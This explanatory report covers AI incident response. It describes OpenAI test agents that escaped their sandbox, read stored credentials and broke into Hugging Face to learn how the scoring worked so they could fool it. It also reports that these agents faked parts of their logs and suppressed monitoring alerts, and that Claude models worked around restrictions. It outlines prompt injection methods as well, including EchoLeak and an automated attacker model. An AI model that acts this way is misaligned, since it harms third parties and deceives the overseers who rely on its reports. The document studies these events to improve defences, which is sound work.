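On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data. It had no idea yet that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, on a Sunday, its monitoring picked up a new problem on its own network. These times, in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Time on 19 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
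| 14:43 | Agents are reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the test, and the agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems in that time. Investigating before acting is normal practice, and at noon the responders did not know how serious the alert was. But pausing a test is less disruptive than pausing a public service, so by the earlier rule of thumb even a doubtful alert would have justified a pause.

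On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them during its own response. The name of an OpenAI server and an account that the agents had used also appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI told the public the next day, 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The incident was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

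The statement of 21 July said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI noticed the break-in on its own as it happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the August report that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it ended.

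Containment continued after the announcement and showed that even a company with OpenAI's resources can lack a complete list of the models it is running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it got little use.

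The agents had also used accounts on four other services. A week after its first statement, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of services where its models had used accounts. In a July article, Forlini could not establish when the FBI learned of the break-in.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to OpenAI, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and understanding it took people from several teams. The company is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The protocol will set severity levels, name the teams that must take part, and specify who decides on pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying others and restarting.

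Some changes are meant to speed up the response. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Its new pausing rule then gives responders another 30 minutes, so up to an hour can pass. Engineers are building tools to stop every run of a given test at once, and software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but weak evidence, because the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, and a detector usually catches the case it was built around. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and responders let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

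### What outsiders could check

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

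Two of its findings matter to other responders. In about 7% of the records, agents had successfully faked parts of the account of what they did, though only on a small scale. An investigator who trusted an agent's own log would have misread those parts. METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had worked out within hours how to produce the test answers. OpenAI had described them as looking for those answers, and a company that accepted that explanation might lock the answers away and expect the problem to stop.

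METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI's lawyers, not reporting to the public. The dates and decisions in OpenAI's account therefore rest mostly on OpenAI's word, although Hugging Face's disclosure supports some of them.

METR writes that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. Few investigators mention this pressure, though any who depend on a company's invitation face it.

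### The lawsuits

By August several states were asking questions. Alabama had opened an investigation, and OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about safety. It seeks court-ordered changes, $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and any profits from the practices. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to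 single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports the company had published.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has partly conceded the point about warning signs, accepting in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Boone notes that the complaint also uses a later OpenAI report about agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts inside the company. Lawyers elsewhere will have noticed that a candid review can be used in a complaint. They may advise clients to write less, although a company that hid such facts could face a worse legal case later.

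### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had a case with much less damage and a longer delay. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

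In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both descriptions are reasonable. Nobody seems to have acted on the tip, so its effect was small. But the police had no way to know that an AI model had sent it, and a more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. The complaints address that the federal practices recommend would not have helped, because a police officer who reads a useless tip has no reason to contact an AI company. Only the operator is likely to notice an agent's mistake that looks like a person's.

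The two months also cover two delays, one in finding the tip and one in telling the police. If Anthropic needed most of that time to find the tip, it needs better monitoring. If it found the tip early and then took weeks to tell the police, it needs a rule about who decides to notify them. Organisations should therefore record the dates of discovery and notification separately.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a broad measure to take over a tip that went to a spam folder, but it is sensible while nobody knows how many other websites the models have contacted. Tests without this access cannot show how a model behaves on the live internet, though.

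### A weakness in a deployed assistant

Both of those cases began inside an AI developer. EchoLeak, a weakness in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is closer to the mail-order company's problem. Copilot can read a company's e-mail and documents. A stranger could have used indirect prompt injection in an e-mail to make it leak that material without the recipient clicking on anything.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

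Because Microsoft runs the service, one repair protected every customer without their having to install anything. But for about four months, customers relied on an assistant with a serious weakness they didn't know about. If they had known, some might have stopped Copilot from reading external email. Microsoft could hardly have warned them all without also alerting attackers, so its silence is defensible, but it meant that even well-prepared customers couldn't respond to the weakness.

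EchoLeak was also an easier test than a real attack, because the people who found it explained it to Microsoft so that it could be fixed, and kept quiet until it was safe. The case gives some evidence of how fast a provider can repair a weakness, but little of how it would trace stolen data or decide which customers to warn.

### The cases side by side

The Hugging Face break-in takes up two columns because the two companies had such different roles in it.

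| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic (false tip) | Microsoft (EchoLeak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of detection | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | Its own monitoring, after Hugging Face's disclosure | Apparently Anthropic; the police did not recognise the tip as AI-made | Outside researchers |
| Time to detect | At most 5 days from entry | 8 days from entry to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Up to about 2 months | Unclear how long the weakness had existed |
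| Time to notify | Police and public within 5 days of entry | Hugging Face on the day of the link; the public a day later | About 2 months after the tip, including detection | The public about 5 months after the researchers' report |
| Containment | Closed the way in, rebuilt machines, cancelled credentials | Stopped the test, then the models | Suspended live internet access for internal evaluations | Repaired the service on its own servers |
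| Public account | First disclosure in July, fuller timeline later that month | First statement in July, 37-page report in August | Report in October | Public notice in June 2025 |

OpenAI was slow to detect the break-in but quick to tell Hugging Face once it had found the link. Hugging Face did well on both counts, though it had an advantage because a company usually watches its production systems more closely than an AI laboratory watches its tests. Four columns are far too few to rank companies, and the starting points differ, since a provider has more time to deal with a weakness that nobody has exploited than a victim has to deal with a break-in.

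### Responses in thousands of news reports

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one media article representing each entry. They used a language model to extract the responses described in the articles, and classified 6,893 of the entries. An entry could receive several labels, for instance if a company withdrew a product and a customer sued.

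They began with an existing list from MIT of measures for reducing AI risk, and found that it had no place for much of what people do after a failure. So they added four categories. The examples here are illustrations:

| Added category | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | A company switches off a faulty feature |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A state sues the developer |
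| Financial, economic and market controls | A company pays compensation |
| Avoidance and denial | A company disputes that its system was at fault |

These four categories received between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries had at least one of them. A plan that covers only better testing, training and oversight would therefore leave out something that happens after most reported incidents. A company should expect to restrict a system, face legal action or make a payment, and should decide beforehand who handles each.

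Denial is only one of the four categories, so the figures don't mean that 40% of responses are evasive. Some of the responses also came from parties other than the company at fault. In one of the study's examples, a US court fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as harmful in itself, because it can delay the information that regulators and courts need to reduce the harm. They draw this argument from research on industrial safety and have not measured the delay. The argument fits a company that denies a real fault, but a company that correctly denies a false accusation would get the same label, and the public would be worse off if that company kept quiet.

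The method favours responses that make news early. An article written on 21 July about the Hugging Face break-in could report OpenAI's promise to investigate, but not the shutdown of the model four days later or the revised plan in August. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not check whether anyone carried out the reported actions, or whether those actions worked. The study is a good guide to what people announce after AI incidents, but readers cannot tell from it which responses reduce harm.

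### How prepared are countries and companies?

Governments have mostly built institutions before reporting systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from post-incident reviews, and cross-border exercises.

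A group at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote the study, with contributors from several continents and many Chinese technology companies. They warn readers not to treat it as a ranking. Public information can show that a government has set up a reporting channel, but not whether anyone staffs it at night. Exercises that governments keep secret may also be missing. Still, companies in other countries can't easily use a reporting channel that nobody has announced, so the low figure probably reflects a real gap.

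The evidence on companies is less direct. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, researched by the Ponemon Institute, found that 63% of the 600 organisations it covered, all of which had suffered a data breach, had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Such a policy may say only which tools staff may use, so probably well under 37% had a tested plan for AI incidents. Organisations in general could be somewhat better prepared than these figures suggest, because IBM sells security and AI governance products and organisations that have just had a breach may be less prepared than others.

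Even a count of incident response plans would be a poor measure of readiness. It would include OpenAI, which had a plan in June 2026, and probably many companies whose staff have never opened theirs.

### The incidents nobody reports

All this evidence comes from incidents that somebody made public. California's complaint is a rare indication of how many were not. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders knew of about a third of them at most, even though OpenAI had published more than many other companies.

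Leaving out unreported incidents could make responses look worse than they are. Suppose a hundred companies each have an incident. Ninety stop it within an hour and tell nobody, while the other ten take ten days and end up in the news. Anyone who studied only the news would conclude that a typical response takes ten days, even though most of the companies needed an hour or less.

They could also make responses look better. A company that never notices its agent on someone else's website has no detection time to report, so the figures leave out the slowest cases. The Philadelphia tip would have been left out too if Anthropic had not found it. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

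Comparisons between companies are also less reliable, because the companies that publish the most detail are the easiest to criticise. OpenAI's report gives times to the minute, so anyone can calculate its five and a half hours on 19 July. A company that wrote only that it "responded promptly" might have taken twice as long without readers being able to tell.

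## Why does written guidance lag behind prompt-level attacks?

OpenAI already had an incident response plan when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but their behaviour did not fit the plan's categories. Writers of public guidance face the same problem for longer, because they have to finish a text, agree on it and persuade other organisations to use it while attackers keep changing their methods. Prompt-level attacks, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, work through the text a model reads. The delay is hardest to avoid with these attacks because a new version may need only new text.

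The mail-order company has already seen this on a small scale. Its engineer found a second planted product sheet with slightly different wording, and the stranger could quickly write a third. If the company reported both sheets and an agency wrote guidance about them, the stranger would probably have switched to something else long before the guidance came out.

### Minutes for an attacker, months for an author

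NIST published a draft of the third revision of SP 800-61, its incident response guide, on 3 April 2024 and took comments until 20 May, according to a note on the web page of the second revision, NIST (2012). IR-OS's *NIST SP 800-61*, a reference page about the guide, dates the final text to 3 April 2025, a year after the draft. NIST presumably spent most of the ten and a half months after comments closed turning them into a final text. It also had to write the draft first, so the full revision took more than a year.

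The process is slow for good reasons. Organisations in many countries use the guide, so a mistake would spread widely and take years to correct. Other documents go through similar stages, such as the exercises used to develop the JCDC playbook and the governing board's approval of the Coalition for Secure AI's framework. A company that contributes a real case will usually want its lawyers to read the text first, for the same reasons that lawyers are wary of sharing incident reports.

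The delay continues after publication, because each organisation has to read the document, change its own playbook and train its staff. If the mail-order company revises its plan twice a year, its staff first look at new guidance three months after publication, on average.

Authors also need well-documented incidents to write about. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the collection of abstracts from its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, includes a talk by Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, whose group compared the documentation of AI incidents with that in aviation and cybersecurity. The group found that AI incident documentation contains too little information about the systems and relies too much on second-hand accounts. It recommends a federal database with compulsory disclosure. The lack of good documentation may help explain why the JCDC playbook's worked example is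 the MathGPT attack, which was already public, so CISA didn't have to persuade a company to release it.

### More wordings than anyone can list

If an attacker can write each sentence of a ten-sentence hostile text in five ways without changing its effect, the text has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible versions. A filter that lists 10,000 of them would recognise about 0.1%. A real attacker could also use more sentences and more phrasings.

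In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C advises developers to be wary of filters that block known bad content, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes some staff members' posts without their surnames.

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection begins with a filter that scans for "known adversarial templates". One template can match many similar wordings, so this is better than a list of exact sentences, but it still depends on somebody having seen the attack before. The filter needs few resources and will catch people who copy a published attack, but attackers who adapt often get past published defences.

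Software can now adapt attacks too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model the company trained to attack its own browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The attacking model could try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reacted and improve the attack before committing to it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed and no outside report had described. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

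Outsiders would find this harder, because OpenAI's attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning. But the experiment suggests that human patience no longer limits the number of new attack variants.

### No single flaw to number and patch

Once a flaw in ordinary software has a catalogue number and a patch, an author can state in one line which version to install. That advice is still right if a later attacker exploits the same flaw in a different way.

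A class of attack can have a lasting remedy. SQL is the language many programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types SQL into a form on a website, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A guide that recommended parameterised queries twenty years ago would need no correction today, however many new attacks people have invented since.

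Language models have no such remedy. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions or mark which parts of the input are data. In David C's view, these measures impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Engineers can normally fix such a program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the confusion comes from how the model works, so the risk remains after every fix. The mail-order assistant fits this description. It was allowed to read customer records, and a stranger who was not allowed to see them got it to fetch forty.

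A developer can still repair a weakness in one product, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But that repair doesn't protect other assistants, and their owners have no version number to check. Guidance for those owners has to cover how to design the system, what to let it do and what to monitor. This takes longer to write and adopt than an instruction to install an update.

### What officials and developers say about a fix

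David C writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection, and warns about products whose sellers claim to "stop" it. Organisations should instead treat it as a risk that remains, and if a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. OpenAI sells the agent in question and has an incentive to sound confident about its safety, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

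These statements are a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since, but the official view has changed little. In their 2026 guidance, Australia's cybersecurity agency, CISA and four others still expect input controls to help only partly. This doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. David C writes about current models, and somebody may yet design one that keeps instructions and data apart.

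People disagree more about the value of a partial defence. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since it was named in 2022, rejects the common argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough because no security measure is perfect. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection every time if programmers apply them correctly, and if somebody forgets to use one, correcting the mistake restores complete protection. Willison argues that if defences against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, no online system that relied on a SQL database would be safe.

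OpenAI answers that better defences make attacks harder and more expensive, even though some still succeed. Which argument is stronger depends on the attacker. A defence that blocks 99% of attempts stops nearly everyone who tries only once. Someone who keeps trying needs 100 attempts on average, assuming each has the same independent 1% chance of success, and a program can make 100 attempts very quickly. People who write guidance can recommend such a defence, but they can't say it solves the problem, so their advice needs revisiting in a way that the advice on SQL injection did not.

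The history of SQL injection also shows how slowly people adopt advice, even when it solves the problem. According to David C, researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protections against it. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their applications.

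### What public documents leave out

Authors also leave things out on purpose, because a public playbook reaches attackers as easily as defenders. Some attackers now use AI to read published material. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes an attacker's testing laboratory that came to light in June. AI agents there searched security research for new techniques, tried them in test environments and reported what worked.

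That case concerned malware designed to evade security products, not prompt injection, and GAO took it from industry reports. But similar agents could also read CISA's playbooks. Guidance writers therefore tend to describe a prompt-level attack by its type and effect and omit its text, which means a company can't use the description to test its own assistant.

Leaving out the attack text is most useful while an attack still works and few people know of it. Once researchers have published the details, a government document that omits them does little to hinder attackers. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), for example, describes a way to plant false records in an agent's memory, and the researchers announced that they would release their code. An attacker who follows the research can find all of this, but the mail-order company's IT manager, who reads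 only official guidance, probably can't. Warnings sent through restricted channels, such as those marked TLP:AMBER, can include more detail, but only member organisations receive them.

### Measuring the lag

Public dates give a rough idea of the delays:

| Document | Starting point | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook, worked example | Attack on MathGPT, January 2023 | January 2025 | 2 years |
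| Coalition for Secure AI, sample playbook for prompt injection | Date in the file, 30 April 2024 | 27 October 2025 | 18 months, but see below |
| NIST's SP 800-61, revision 3 | Public draft, 3 April 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 1 year |
| NIST's report on its May workshop | Workshop, 14 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 5½ months |
| Federal key practices | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 3 months |

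The JCDC and Hugging Face rows give the time from an incident to a document, while the SP 800-61 row gives the time from one version of a text to the next and leaves out the time NIST spent on the draft.

The coalition's apparent 18-month delay is doubtful because it is inferred from a file date that may be a placeholder. At least three of the coalition's sample playbooks, including one for a memory attack called MINJA, list the same creation time of midnight on 30 April 2024. But the paper that introduced MINJA, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dates from March 2025. Unless the coalition's writers knew of the attack almost a year early, somebody probably copied the date from a template. In that case, they produced the MINJA sample in eight months at most, and the prompt-injection sample may be equally recent.

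The federal key practices came out quickly. Johnson reported their release on 16 October, 97 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and called them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments in which developers test models. It probably helped that the practices are voluntary and could build on existing guidance, including SP 800-61, and that NIST had held its workshop two months before the break-in.

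However, the practices don't show that governments can respond to a new prompt injection in three months. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them for control incidents, which exclude the results of prompt injection. The agencies also had to say how a laboratory should restrict and stop its own agents, which doesn't require describing any hostile text. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of how organisations carry out the practices, and have labelled the document version 1.0.

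### Twelve years between revisions

At the May workshop, Nelson presented a short history of NIST's response guide that went from 2004 straight to 2012. It left out a revision. The full list is:

| Date | Edition | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1991 | SP 800-3, the predecessor | |
| 16 January 2004 | SP 800-61 | 12 years 2 months |
| 7 March 2008 | Revision 1 | 4 years 2 months |
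| 6 August 2012 | Revision 2 | 4 years 5 months |
| 3 April 2025 | Revision 3 | 12 years 8 months |

Grance, Kent and Kim (2004) wrote the original SP 800-61, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. The edition missing from the slide is by Scarfone, Grance and Masone (2008).

NIST revised its incident response guide about every four years until 2012, then left it unchanged for more than twelve years. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so the current edition was older than the term for about the last three years of that period. But the old edition's general steps still worked, and a team could prepare for, detect, contain and review a prompt injection as it would any other incident.

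### What a gap proves

Advice can still be current when its example is old. Replacing an exposed key, as MathGPT's operators did, is as sensible in 2026 as it was in 2023, whatever prompt exposed it. But the list of prompts they filtered is probably of little use now.

The same document can therefore contain parts that age at very different speeds:

| Part of a document | How soon it ages |
|---|---|
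| Known hostile wordings | At once |
| Names and descriptions of types of attack | Over months or a few years |
| Which components to isolate, and how | When people start building systems differently |
| Who decides, whom to call, which evidence to keep | Slowly |

Checking which of a playbook's steps would fail against a recent attack is a better way to tell whether it is out of date than looking at the date on its cover. The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection does badly on this test because everything depends on the opening scan. The later steps don't depend on the attack's wording and would still work if the scan caught the attack.

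A gap in dates also doesn't show that the gap harmed anyone. Showing that would require finding a team that followed the guidance and failed because the attack was newer than the text. The incidents of 2026 seem to have had other causes. For example, OpenAI's responders already knew about the agents' message board when they let the test continue. The evidence for harm is stronger when a plan lacks a whole category, as OpenAI's did, than when it lacks the latest wording.

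### A simple model of the delay

A small calculation, with invented figures, illustrates which parts of the delay matter most. Suppose a team publishes a new edition of its guidance every *T* months and stops adding attacks *d* months before each publication, while attackers produce *v* new variants a month.

On publication day, the text already lacks the *v* × *d* variants that appeared while the authors were finishing it. Just before the next edition, it lacks *v* × (*T* + *d*). The number rises steadily in between, so a reader on an average day faces

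*v* × (*T*/2 + *d*)

variants that the text does not name. With a new edition every 12 months, 7 months of drafting and 2 variants a month, that is 2 × (6 + 7) = 26. The reader faces 14 on the best day and 38 on the worst.

| Schedule | Unnamed variants on an average day |
|---|---|
| New edition every 12 months, 7 months of drafting | 26 |
| New edition every 6 months, 7 months of drafting | 20 |
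| New edition every 12 months, 3½ months of drafting | 19 |
| Continuous publication, 7 months of drafting | 14 |

Shortening drafting by a month removes two variants from the average, twice as many as shortening the interval between editions by a month. An agency that wants to reduce its lag should therefore examine how long approval takes before promising more frequent editions. If drafting takes seven months, publishing every six months would also mean working on two editions at once.

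The model's weakest assumption is that *v* is two a month. That rate is plausible only for variants that differ enough to need their own description, because attackers can produce thousands of new wordings. The model also counts every variant equally, although one that leaks forty records matters far more than one that makes a chatbot swear.

Its most misleading feature is that it treats every unnamed variant as a problem. Advice often works against attacks that its authors had never heard of. If only a share *q* of new variants gets past the advice, the average falls to

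*q* × *v* × (*T*/2 + *d*)

With the original schedule and *q* at 10%, a reader faces 2.6 troublesome variants instead of 26. Changing only the schedule leaves at least 14, even with continuous publication. On these figures, guidance writers would do more good by making their advice depend less on the wording of an attack than by writing it faster.

### Does guidance need to keep up?

Some specialists would go further and say that guidance doesn't need to track the wording of attacks at all, because good guidance deals with consequences. If an assistant has sent out customer records, the company has to stop the assistant, save the evidence and warn the customers, whatever the planted text was. David C likewise advises designers to focus more on restricting what a system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model. The mail-order company's database limit, for example, works against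 the stranger's third product sheet as well as the first.

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services took a similar position at the May workshop. According to the abstracts NIST published, Saul thinks responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline", even if many plans are out of date. Teams apply the same planning cycle to new assets, new colleagues and new kinds of failure.

Stable guidance also has value because each new edition makes readers compare it with the last one, change their procedures and retrain people. A small company that has just trained its staff on one version is unlikely to want another six months later. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists stability over time as one of the main themes from NIST's workshops on the profile, which applies the agency's general security framework to AI.

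NIST's incident response guide has also become more general. The 2008 edition by Scarfone and colleagues included advice on handling specific types of incident. NIST announced revision 3 as a guide to building incident response into an organisation's wider management of security risk. A guide of that kind has less detail on any particular attack, so it should need fewer corrections.

This argument is right about wordings, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else alone. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the workshop that two common opinions are both wrong: that AI is ordinary IT and the existing plan covers it, and that AI needs a completely new plan. Lambros thinks the classical response cycle still applies but has a "crack" in each phase, which AI agents widen until current plans stop working:

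- **Detection:** the signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning, where ordinary tools don't look.
- **Containment:** responders have to restrict what an agent may do, when they are used to isolating part of a network.
- **Recovery:** they have to produce evidence for those who govern the system, as well as repaired software.
- **Forensics:** they can't reproduce what happened unless somebody recorded the necessary conditions beforehand.

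Lambros works for a company that sells security for AI agents, and so has an interest in the problems being serious. Still, James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, made a related point to the same audience. He argued that traditional investigation methods were not made for AI systems whose activity is short-lived and often goes unrecorded.

These problems come from new kinds of system, which let old attacks have new effects, and not from new wording in the attacks. For example, once assistants had a memory, a playbook that ended with closing the attacker's account was wrong and had to be revised. Detection also needs attention more often than the rest of a plan, because people who monitor a system must have some idea of what an attack looks like.

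NIST already separates the names of attacks from the steps for responding to them, to some extent. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with an added index of attacks on agents, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy gives researchers and standards writers a common set of names. The draft's number includes the year, which suggests that NIST expects to issue more editions. A response guide can refer to a taxonomy like this instead of repeating it, so that NIST can revise the names without changing the response steps.

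OpenAI has a much faster method that involves no public document. When its attacking model finds a new type of prompt injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards. It then sends the new version to all users of the Atlas browser, who don't have to read or adopt anything. OpenAI gives no figures for how long this takes or how many attacks still succeed. The lessons also stay mostly inside the company, so a shop whose assistant runs on another company's model has to wait for its own provider to respond or for somebody to write the lesson down.

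### What the May 2026 workshop said about NIST's guide

NIST held the workshop partly to find out whether its guidance needed changing. In the invitation, NIST promised that the results would inform updates to existing guidelines as well as new recommendations. The agenda included an hour of group discussions, in which practitioners could say what worked and what didn't. Some groups dealt with cybersecurity incidents that affect AI systems, and others with misuse and malfunction.

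Raunak and Cihon opened the day by showing the response cycle from revision 3 and asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents that result from AI are any different. They already had two pieces of work in mind. One would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, including prompt injection. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where national security or public safety is at stake.

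Nelson, who co-wrote revision 3, asked more narrowly which example incidents would justify new guidance in SP 800-61. That question is a good way to decide when to revise. An incident in which the team followed the guide and the harm continued would justify new guidance, but a prompt injection with unfamiliar wording would not if a team that followed the guide would still have contained it. Nelson also reminded the audience that the guide is for response teams in every kind of organisation. Revision 3 doesn't assume that these teams use AI for defence.

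The official report on the workshop came out on 2 November, five months after the event. In its bulletin, NIST lists an update to SP 800-61 among the key areas for future work, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. So the participants evidently did not think the existing guidance was sufficient, though most of the speakers wanted to adapt it rather than replace it. NIST had published the October practices with NSA and CISA 17 days before the report.

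The bulletin gives no date for the next revision of SP 800-61. If NIST published a draft in the spring of 2027 and again took a year to finish it, revision 4 would appear in the spring of 2028.

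## How can a plan stay useful against attacks it does not name?

If NIST publishes revision 4 of its guide in the spring of 2028, the mail-order company's assistant will have answered almost a million messages in the meantime. Some of them may contain attacks that no guidance describes. The company can still prepare, because attackers who invent new wording usually want familiar results, such as customers' records or a refund. CISA has found that attacks run by AI agents also exploit familiar weaknesses.

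### Triggers based on effects

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection starts when a scan recognises hostile text. A trigger based on effects instead starts the response when the system does something it shouldn't, such as sending data out, calling an unexpected tool or changing a permission. The shop could rewrite its rule like this:

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wording | If a message or document matches a known hostile template, suspend the session |
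| Effect | If an outgoing e-mail contains a customer's details and that customer is not the recipient, hold the e-mail and alert the engineer on call |

This rule doesn't depend on wording, and neither does the shop's existing check for replies that draw on more than one customer's record. The rule also catches a reply that contains only one record, if that record belongs to the wrong customer.

The new rule also has gaps. If a thief has broken into a customer's mailbox, an e-mail sending the customer's details there passes because the address is correct. The rule doesn't catch data that the assistant has reworded beyond recognition, or data that leaves by a route other than e-mail. It also misses a planted document that changes the returns policy, because no customer details leave. A false record in the assistant's memory has no visible effect until a later conversation uses it.

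Further rules can close some of these gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the arguments of each tool call (the values the agent passes to the tool) and how often calls fail. The shop could hold any refund to a bank account that the customer has never used. It could also alert the engineer when the database suddenly refuses many lookups, since the assistant may be trying things it shouldn't. Permissions are the easiest case because a customer-service assistant has no good reason to change its own access, so software can block every attempt. The false returns policy would still get through, and the company would have to find it by checking a sample of answers or reading complaints.

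Effect-based triggers also act late. A wording filter can remove hostile text before the model reads it, but an effect appears only after the model has been deceived. This matters less if the shop checks actions before they take effect. Checking an e-mail before it is sent takes a few minutes, but if the shop only reviews the log an hour later, the records are already gone. The shop should therefore check irreversible actions in advance, and can leave reversible ones, such as a changed delivery date, to a log review.

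Holding e-mails also delays some harmless replies. Suppose 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily replies properly contain someone else's details, perhaps because a customer has sent a present to a friend. The rule would hold 20 harmless replies a day, and at two minutes each, a clerk would spend 40 minutes releasing them. The shop can accept this because the customers still get their answers. The wording filter is inexpensive and sometimes gives an earlier warning, so the shop can keep it as long as no other step depends on it.

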